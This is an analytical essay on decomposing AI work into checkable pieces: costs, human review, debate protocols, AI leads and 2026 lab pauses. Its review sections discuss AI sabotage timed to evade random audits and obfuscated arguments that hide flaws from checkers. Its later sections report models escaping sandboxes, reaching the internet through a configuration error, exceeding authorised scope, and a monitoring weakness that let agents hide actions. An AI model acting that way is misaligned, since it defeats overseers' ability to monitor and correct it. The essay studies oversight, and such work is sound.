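Before the merge, the agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, reread 72 billion cached tokens, and wrote 690 million. This would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

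That comparison is between AI and people, so it doesn't measure how much time splitting saved. At 100 tokens per second, a single agent would need 80 days to write 690 million tokens, about seven times as long as the port took. But a single agent wouldn't have written all those reviews. If it needed only a quarter as many tokens, it could have written them in 20 days, plus time waiting for tests. Splitting probably saved time here, though far less than a 64-fold speedup.

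The 11 days also leave out the years in which people wrote the tests. Sumner started Bun in 2021, and the tests already existed when he decided to port it. A new project would have to produce its own tests, and agents can write only some of them before they know the design.

### Other large builds in 2026

| Project | Agents | Time | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | up to 64 | 11 days | about 1 million lines | about $165,000 |
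| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines | just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | hundreds | nearly a week | over 1 million lines | trillions of tokens |
| Python to TypeScript port | hundreds | a weekend | 165,000 lines | 27 million tokens for the main part |

A parallel job can quickly become a sequential one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes starting with hundreds of independent tests, so that each agent could work on a different failure. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra 15 agents were no help.

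Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler. GCC compiled most of Linux, and the new compiler compiled the remaining files, which were chosen at random. If the resulting system failed to run, the fault was in those files, and agents could narrow it down further. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files. This worked because a reliable compiler already existed. Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each worked separately, and the agents needed another method to find them. New features often broke old ones. The finished compiler can build Linux, but it still relies on GCC for some steps and produces slow code.

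The browser came from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* first describes agents of equal status that reserved tasks through a shared file. Twenty of them got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other's reservations to end. Removing the reservations didn't help enough, since agents with no one in charge avoided the difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners, who created tasks, from workers, who did them without talking to other workers. Cursor also tried an agent that combined everybody's work, but dropped it because it held up the others.

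Cursor hasn't given a cost in dollars, but one trillion tokens at $1 per million would cost $1 million. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works". Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, writes that Cursor expected imperfections and never meant outsiders to use the browser.

Mike Krieger, who helps lead a product team at Anthropic, ported the program from Python to TypeScript, another programming language. The weekend was the quick part of the job. Anthropic says he ran the whole translation three times, throwing away the first two results and improving the rules after each, and that Claude then tested and repaired the program on four consecutive nights.

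Three of these four projects had an existing program to compare their work against, so agents could work on separate pieces and each piece could be checked quickly.

### Experiments and manufacturing

Faster models speed up sequential computer work, such as the twenty-disk puzzle that takes 12 days at one move per second. They don't shorten a 1,000-hour endurance test, which takes six weeks whichever system designed the part, or the time it takes to grow cells, cure a resin or get a component from a factory.

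These delays make the choice between a unified agent and a decomposed system matter less in relative terms. Suppose a project needs five rounds of designing, building and testing, and the building and testing take 30 days each time. These are invented numbers:

| Design method | Design days per round | Rounds | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified agent | 4 | 5 | 170 |
| Decomposed, three times slower | 12 | 5 | 210 |
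| Decomposed, three times slower, one round fewer | 12 | 4 | 168 |
| Decomposed, three times slower, one round more | 12 | 6 | 252 |
| Decomposed, four times faster | 1 | 5 | 155 |

Tripling the design time adds 40 days, or 24%, to the whole project, while designing four times faster saves only 15 days. The number of rounds matters much more, and a slow design process that avoids one failed prototype roughly breaks even on time.

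Decomposition could increase or reduce the number of rounds. Checking every part before anyone builds it should catch some errors that would otherwise ruin a prototype. But agents that each see one part may miss faults that appear only when the parts come together, as Carlini's agents did with certain pairs of files. Such a fault took some computing and debugging time in his project, whereas it could delay a physical project by a month.

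A project with enough equipment can also build several designs in each round, which takes more material but no extra time. Each additional design probably helps less than the one before. On the computer tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

### When splitting saves time

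Let each piece of a job take *g* minutes of useful work, plus *h* minutes for briefing an agent, checking the answer and passing it on. Let *w* be the total number of pieces divided by the number in the longest chain, so that *w* is roughly how many can run at once. With enough agents, and with pieces of equal size, the split job takes

(1 + *h*/*g*) / *w*

times as long as a single agent that needs no briefs or separate checks. Splitting saves time only if *w* is greater than 1 + *h*/*g*.

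| Kind of work | Pieces that can run at once | Effect of splitting on calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program file by file, with tests | very many | large saving until the pieces have to work together |
| Searching many separate sources | many | large saving, such as the cut of up to 90% that Anthropic reported for research |
| Writing new software | some, if someone can find the boundaries | modest saving, or a loss if agents coordinate badly |
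| Finding one fault in a connected system | about one | no saving, unless a reference can isolate the fault |
| Following a chain of dependent steps | one | always a loss |
| Building and testing physical things | limited by equipment | little effect unless the number of rounds changes |

Whether splitting a job saves time can depend on the size of the pieces. Suppose two pieces can run at once and each handover takes two minutes. The split job takes 60% as long as a single agent would with ten-minute pieces, but 150% as long with one-minute pieces. A project that cuts work finely so that people can check it may therefore lose time on a job that a commercial team would finish early, unless the finer cuts also reveal more pieces that can run in parallel.

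## How much human review does checkable work need?

If a person spends two minutes checking each of a million steps, the checking takes about 33,000 hours, or 17 person-years. Two minutes is an optimistic assumption for any step that needs thought. At that rate, checking the depth-6 tree of consultations would take slightly more than 17 person-years, and checking the depth-10 tree would take about 185,000. One judgment per step may also be too few. With seven per step, as in Ought's film-review experiment, checking the million steps would take 117 person-years.

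At $100 an hour, 33,000 hours of review would cost $3.3 million. A large AI project could pay that, so money is not the main difficulty. A hundred reviewers working in parallel would need a little over eight weeks, and a thousand would need less than a week.

Those times assume that the work doesn't have to wait for the checks. If a person had to approve each step in a chain like MAKER's before the next could start, the two-minute checks alone would take 3.8 years, even with reviewers working around the clock. The project could instead continue working while checks were pending, but it would have to redo everything that depended on a rejected step.

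### What a sample can find

Reviewers can save time by checking only some of the steps. If they check a random fraction *f*, and *B* of all the steps are bad, the chance that they look at one or more bad steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*B*

For a million steps at two minutes each, that gives:

| Share checked | Review hours | Chance of finding any, with 1 bad step | With 10 bad steps | With 100 bad steps |
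|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 3,333 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 16,667 | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

Sampling is a good way to estimate a system's error rate but a poor way to find rare mistakes. If people check 10,000 random steps out of a million and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 steps are wrong. That many errors may be acceptable in a long report, but not in a machine that fails if any part is wrong.

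Reviewers also miss some of the bad steps they check. If they notice 80% of them, a 1% sample is only as effective as a 0.8% sample checked by reviewers who miss nothing, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad steps falls from 63% to 55%.

Deliberate sabotage is the hardest case, since one bad step may be enough to cause the harm. A 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including that step. Random audits work better in training, where a system does many jobs. If it sabotaged one step in every job, a 1% audit would have a 95% chance of catching it within 300 jobs. But if it behaved well until the one job that mattered, the audit would have only a 1% chance of catching the sabotage.

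### Summarising books in pieces

People can also save time by relying on a model's answers to small subtasks when they judge a larger one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote or compared summaries for individual steps, working from the same short text as the model.

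The team's workers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary. Together, this took more than 50 times as long as one of the decomposed tasks. For a single passage, a worker spent about 2.5 minutes reading, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes choosing between two written by the model. Workers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, so each comparison took only about 1.8 minutes including the reading. The project collected about 100,000 summaries and comparisons. In the same number of hours, people reading whole books could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

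The saving is per training example, not per book. Someone who checked every passage's summary against the passage would have to read the entire book and the summaries. The team saved time because the model learned from judgments scattered over many books and then summarised new ones without human checks. A model trained only on judgments from the opening section of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on every part of the tree.

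The summaries were mostly much worse than people's. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of them. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which had not seen the rest of the chapter, wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. A reviewer one level up, who saw only the summaries, would have had no reason to object.

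Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the quality of these summaries is mainly of historical interest. The problem with local review remains because it comes from what the reviewers see, not from the model's ability.

### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, saves human time by using a second AI system to find the step most worth checking. In the simplest version:

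1. System A does the whole job and writes out every step.
2. System B reads the steps and either accepts them or names one that it considers wrong.
3. A person judges only that step. If it is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

Training rewards each debater for winning, which should teach one to avoid errors and the other to find them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps a person must judge stays fixed as the job gets longer. The debaters' computation grows in proportion to *T* log *T* for a job of *T* steps. A million-step job would take a few minutes of review instead of 33,000 hours.

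A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), showed that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation made of *s* simple logical operations by reading only log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million operations that is 23 bits, of which twenty identify where B thinks the error is, one gives A's claimed result at that point, and two give the inputs. A billion operations would take 33. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and checking one logical operation is far easier than judging whether a hinge will open in the cold.

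People also disagree about real questions, which makes human review expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would call the study clearly flawed. If B disputes this estimate, the project asks a number of people and compares their answers with it.

How many people it has to ask depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in human judgment. If the share of people who would answer "yes" to each question moves by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by at most about *K* points. The number of judgments in the published procedure is

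192 × *d*² × log 100, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up

With *K* = 1, this comes to nearly 20 million judgments about a single disputed step. At two minutes each, they would take about 330 person-years, twenty times as long as checking all million steps once. The constants come from a proof, and a practical version would use smaller ones. But the project must also measure people's opinion to within 1/600, which takes a few hundred thousand answers by ordinary polling arithmetic. If *K* is as large as the square root of the number of steps, the theorem offers no saving.

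When everybody would judge a step the same way, one human judgment settles it, so debate takes very little human time. When reasonable people would disagree, debate may need an enormous number of judgments, though that number stays constant as the job gets longer. This difference is a strong reason to divide work into unambiguous steps.

The theorems also require that A can write out its reasoning so fully that people could in principle check all of it, and that both debaters predict human judgments accurately. The people must judge the disputed steps well, since the theorems treat their judgment as the standard of correctness. All the human judgments come during training. When the trained systems do a real job, the project accepts A's output unless B objects. This removes the queue for human reviewers, but no person looks at a decisive design unless the project adds its own review.

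The second debater may not always be necessary. Single-prover protocols are an alternative to debate, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends them to work that depends on human judgment.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a whole argument for a person to check is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long in a form that people can judge. Debaters would then have to expand only part of the argument. Debater A breaks its claim into a few subclaims, debater B picks one to dispute, A breaks that one down, and so on until they reach something a person can judge. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, an argument with a million small steps is only six levels deep.

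This works only if B knows which subclaim to pick. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. The paper called these obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to have factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number *X*, and argues that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but working out which one would require progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would cause trouble in practice, because the argument looks so odd.

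The physics examples were harder to spot. A dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would help the wrong answer if it were true, and is about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. He assumes it and repeats the process. After many rounds he has probably assumed several false things and can use them to defend almost anything.

Honest arguments can look like obfuscated ones. One honest argument tree about a physics problem already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. When the critic says "there must be a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", the judge can't tell whether the argument is obfuscated or the critic is dishonestly attacking a sound one.

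Review then depends on the sampling formula. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for someone to find a flaw by random search, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions had no such argument. They also noted that a project with enough compute to check every step wouldn't need a debate, because it could have a model trained to imitate a human judge check the whole argument.

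*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing who has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, still splits her claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob needs little more computation than Alice does.

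The rule penalizes some honest arguments. If a plan needs a thousand independent steps to work, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance, the whole plan has only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, where stable means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the conclusion much. If she can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even though it is true.

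In software, Alice could get a stable argument by writing many overlapping tests, so that Bob can doubt any one of them and still believe the program works. A stable argument is less likely for a machine whose many parts must all work, unless its designers can test the assembly or build in spare parts. The protocol errs toward rejecting good work rather than accepting bad work. This is sensible for safety, but a project in a race might reject a design that would have worked and lose the time spent on it.

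The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem, and a revised version corrected it in July 2026. The revised paper now describes the protocol as mitigating obfuscation, which is a more modest claim than its title suggests. The theorem also describes ideal players of a game, so it doesn't show how much human time the method would use with real systems.

### What happened to review at one company

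Software companies already face the review problem in ordinary work that nobody split up for safety. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

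The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The review figures changed as follows:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
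| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first two rows are relative to the early-2025 level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. If the shares hold for the same months as the totals, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, to roughly the company's total output before the target.

Careful review grew only as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers handled the extra load by approving more pull requests without comment, and these approvals roughly doubled.

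These changes did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right not to claim more, because these measures can't detect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have lost little because its automated reviewers were good, or because the human reviews it gave up had been catching few problems.

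After the target, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other changes of similar size, and they drew about 9% more comments. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. Conditions there were also favourable, with no limits on AI spending and many new code repositories, so another company might gain less output for the same loss of review.

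Public software projects show a similar pattern, although their figures are harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the author. Contributors who owned little of the code had their pull requests merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for the others. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused much of it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate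 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

AI-written code may take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, so the extra work may depend on the project.

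### Can AI reviewers replace people?

AI reviewers could greatly reduce the hours of human review. Suppose one checks all million steps and flags 2% of them as doubtful. People would take 667 hours to check those 20,000 steps, and another 100 hours to check a random sample of 3,000 steps that the AI approved. The total is 767 hours, about a fortieth of what a full human review would take.

If people find no errors among those 3,000 steps, they can be 95% confident that the AI reviewer wrongly approved fewer than about one step in a thousand. Up to roughly a thousand bad steps could still remain. People can therefore estimate an AI reviewer's average error rate by checking a small sample, but they can't show this way that it misses nothing.

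A reviewer built on the same model as the author may share its mistakes, as voting agents can, unless it has independent evidence such as a test result. The human review multiplier can be very small where thorough tests already exist, because people don't have to judge each piece. The port of Bun had such tests, but designs for new machines don't come with them.

Ordinary AI reviewers also lack the incentives that debate provides. Debate training rewards the critic for finding real errors, and a person settles disputes. A company's review tool may have been trained for another goal, such as writing comments that programmers find helpful. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate these tools.

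When AI reviews the subtasks, people can still audit any step and trace a fault to its source, which has some value. But if no person looks at 98% of the steps, the project is trusting its AI reviewers with those steps, even if each reviewer sees only a small piece. The reason for splitting the work was to avoid that kind of trust.

The company in the study could extend that trust because a programmer can undo a bad change the next day. A decisive act may be impossible to undo, so a project planning one can't rely on finding the remaining errors afterwards.

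### Compared with reviewing a unified agent

A unified agent's work needs review too, so the overhead of decomposition is only the difference between the two amounts of review. Suppose people would spend 5,000 hours inspecting a unified agent's finished design. This number is invented, but it shows how much the overhead depends on the choices above. The last column assumes that the decomposed design also needs this final inspection, because parts that work on their own can fail when combined.

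| Review of the million steps | Hours | Multiplier without a final inspection | Multiplier with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, seven judgments each | 233,333 | 47 | 48 |
| Every step, one judgment each | 33,333 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| AI reviewer, with people checking doubtful steps and a sample | 767 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Random 1% sample | 333 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The low multipliers don't provide the same assurance as the high ones. The 5,000-hour inspection doesn't match any of them, because people who see only a finished design may miss a flaw that its designer deliberately hid. To get comparable assurance from a unified agent, they might have to reconstruct its reasoning, which could take longer than checking steps that were already separated. On a smaller scale, judging one of the book summaries directly required more than 12 hours of reading.

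A rival in a hurry may do almost no review. The multiplier then means little, because its denominator is close to zero, so the extra review time has to be stated in hours. Judging every step once would take 33,000 hours, or eight weeks for a hundred qualified reviewers if the work can continue while they check.

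## How much delay can a leading AI project afford?

An eight-week review takes longer than the top AI model usually keeps its lead. Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks in data up to June 2026. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months.

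A model's time at the top of the ranking can be shorter than its company's lead, because it ends when any model scores higher, even one from the same company. The scores are also less precise than the ranking suggests. Within eight weeks in early 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.6, 156.1 and 156.2 in Epoch AI's table, and the range of uncertainty around each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so ten points is almost nine months of progress. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike, which would make the gaps between them more certain than the scores themselves. Still, several of the 17 changes at the top may have been too small to be meaningful.

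### Leads in late 2026

The top places were still changing in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another combined ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the latest ranked first among coding agents. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174.

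Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay he published in November. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the leads as short.

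Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure, because they show how soon a capability spreads beyond the leading companies.

| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best model to the one that replaces it | median of about 7 weeks | Epoch's index, February 2024 to June 2026 |
| One American laboratory to the next | rarely more than a few months | Amodei's judgement, November 2026 |
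| Closed to open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average | Epoch's index, since January 2026 |
| Closed to open-weight models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 |
| Closed to open-weight models, furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch's visual reasoning test, September 2026 |
| American to Chinese laboratories | rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's judgement, November 2026 |

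The hacking and furniture figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The four-month figure may be a little low. Epoch puts the average gap over the same period at eight points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro scored five months earlier. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for the gap.

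In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does, especially if it is measured by when Chinese developers could advance the frontier themselves instead of following it.

### What release dates hide

All the measured gaps depend on release dates, and a company can have a model for months before anyone outside sees it. Suppose company A finishes a model in March and releases it in April, while company B finishes an equally good one in January and releases it in May. Judging by release dates, A appears to be a month ahead, although B had the capability two months earlier.

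By late 2026, AI companies were holding back more of their models. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Parekh writes that people inside both companies fear what their own unreleased models can do.

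A leader that holds models back is further ahead than its releases suggest, and a rival that does so may be closer than it looks. Releasing a model also helps others catch up, because they can train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants restrictions on the unauthorised distillation of frontier models. A project that kept its best system private would prevent rivals from distilling it, so its lead could last longer than past leads did.

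Combined scores average over many skills, but a decisive act might need only a few. The gap between closed and open-weight models is already longer for hacking than overall. Nobody outside a lab can measure its lead in a skill it hasn't shown to anyone, and the lab itself can only guess at its rivals' abilities.

### Turning extra compute into months

A lead comes in months and a compute multiplier doesn't, so comparing them requires a conversion. Let *m* be the overhead multiplier for compute and *g* the factor by which the price of a fixed capability falls each year. A decomposed project with the same budget as a rival running a unified agent has to wait until prices have fallen by a factor of *m*. After *t* years they have fallen by *g*^*t*, so the wait is

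*t* = ln(*m*)/ln(*g*) years

Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Prices in Epoch's data fall faster, and the last column of the table uses a factor of 50 to show the effect of a faster decline. The multiplier of 3.75 is Anthropic's ratio of multi-agent to single-agent token use, and 15 is its ratio of multi-agent token use to that of an ordinary chat.

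| Compute multiplier | Delay if *g* = 5 | Delay if *g* = 10 | Delay if *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 15 | 20 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 52 months | 36 months | 21 months |

Even the smallest multiplier here costs more than "a few months" unless prices fall very fast. Running the formula backwards, as *m* = *g*^*t*, gives the largest multiplier that fits into a lead:

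| Lead | *g* = 5 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 years | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |

Market prices fall partly because sellers accept thinner margins and buy newer chips, neither of which lowers costs for a project with a fixed stock of chips. If a project's own costs fell only threefold a year, a multiplier of 3.75 would mean a delay of about 14 months, and a multiplier of 15 would mean about 30 months.

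### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that the project can't spend more, which is often untrue. The port of Bun cost about $165,000, so a job of that size would cost about $2.5 million with a multiplier of 15. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, which is $2.5 million about every 16 minutes. A company with that revenue would not wait 14 months for prices to fall.

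Spending more stops helping when a job needs a large share of all the chips a project can get. Parekh gives compute commitments of $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, so neither could spend 3.75 times as much as the other overall, though either could do so on a single job by taking chips from other work.

Even a job that uses every chip is usually delayed less than the formula predicts. Suppose a unified agent would need all the chips for one month at today's efficiency. A decomposed system with a multiplier of 3.75 could start immediately and finish in 3.75 months, a delay of 2.75 months rather than the formula's seven to ten. The delay is shorter if the project moves the job to better models as they appear.

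That last case has an exact answer. Let *D* be the time in years that the unified agent would need at today's efficiency, and let efficiency grow by a factor of *g* each year. By time *T*, the project has done (*g*^*T* − 1)/ln(*g*) years' worth of today's work, and it needs *mD*. Solving for *T*, and subtracting the time the unified agent takes, gives a delay of

ln((1 + *mD* ln *g*)/(1 + *D* ln *g*))/ln(*g*) years

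For *g* = 10, this comes to:

| Time a unified agent would need on every chip | Delay, multiplier of 3.75 | Delay, multiplier of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 month | 1.9 months | 6.1 months |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.2 months | 13 months |
| Unlimited | 6.9 months | 14 months |

The last row is the original formula, so it gives an upper limit for any single job. A decisive act is a single job on most descriptions, and once it is done the multiplier no longer applies to the project.

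The full delay applies when the handicap is permanent, as it would be for a company that put all its research through a decomposed system while its rivals did not. Even the full delay could be too low an estimate in that case, because slower research would also slow the company's own improvements and widen the gap.

Time lost to long chains of steps or queues for human reviewers needs no conversion, since it is already in days and weeks.

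### Delays that laboratories accepted in 2026

The delays that leading projects have already taken are another way to judge how much delay they can accept. There were several in the second half of 2026, none of them for decomposition.

| Company | What it stopped or put off | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | some training of its latest models | a little over two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | training of its most capable models | less than two weeks |
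| OpenAI, September | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | open-ended |
| Anthropic, August | its higher-risk training environments | several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next frontier model | at least six weeks |

OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training again, had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

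Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

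The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had been withheld after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release costs revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, since the company can still use the model. Anthropic's August pause was also partial, because it covered only the riskier environments.

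The November delay is the only one of the five that a company took without an incident prompting it. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the delay. The company can extend it, and Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

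Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". By the conversion above, six weeks is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3, or about 1.6 if prices fall fiftyfold a year. A laboratory that considers six weeks a large sacrifice would presumably not accept a permanent multiplier of 3.75, though it might easily pay 3.75 times as much for one important job.

These delays had done no visible damage by the end of November. Anthropic had just taken the lead on one index, and Parekh judged it level with OpenAI. But both companies had paused, so their relative positions had changed little, and the models they would have trained in that time had not yet come out anywhere. The pauses show that companies will stop for a few weeks under pressure, but they are weak evidence about what a stop of several months would do.

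### Anthropic's lead condition

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

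The policy does not quantify a "significant" lead. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and considered anything under three months insignificant, it would stop waiting after three months even if the safety argument were unfinished. Those three months are equivalent to a permanent compute multiplier of 1.5 to 1.8. With leads as short as those measured in 2026, the company might never have the clear evidence that the commitment requires.

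A second commitment covers the opposite situation, in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it can do the same. Neither commitment requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation proponents of a decisive act expect to face.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to adequate safeguards whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it changed this because, if one developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very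 costly measures or a pause.

Anthropic's November delay went further than these commitments required, because the company was roughly level with OpenAI at the time. The policy therefore sets a minimum, and a company's leaders can choose to delay when they aren't obliged to.

### An extra year or two

Amodei had made a larger proposal two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and developers used that time for alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

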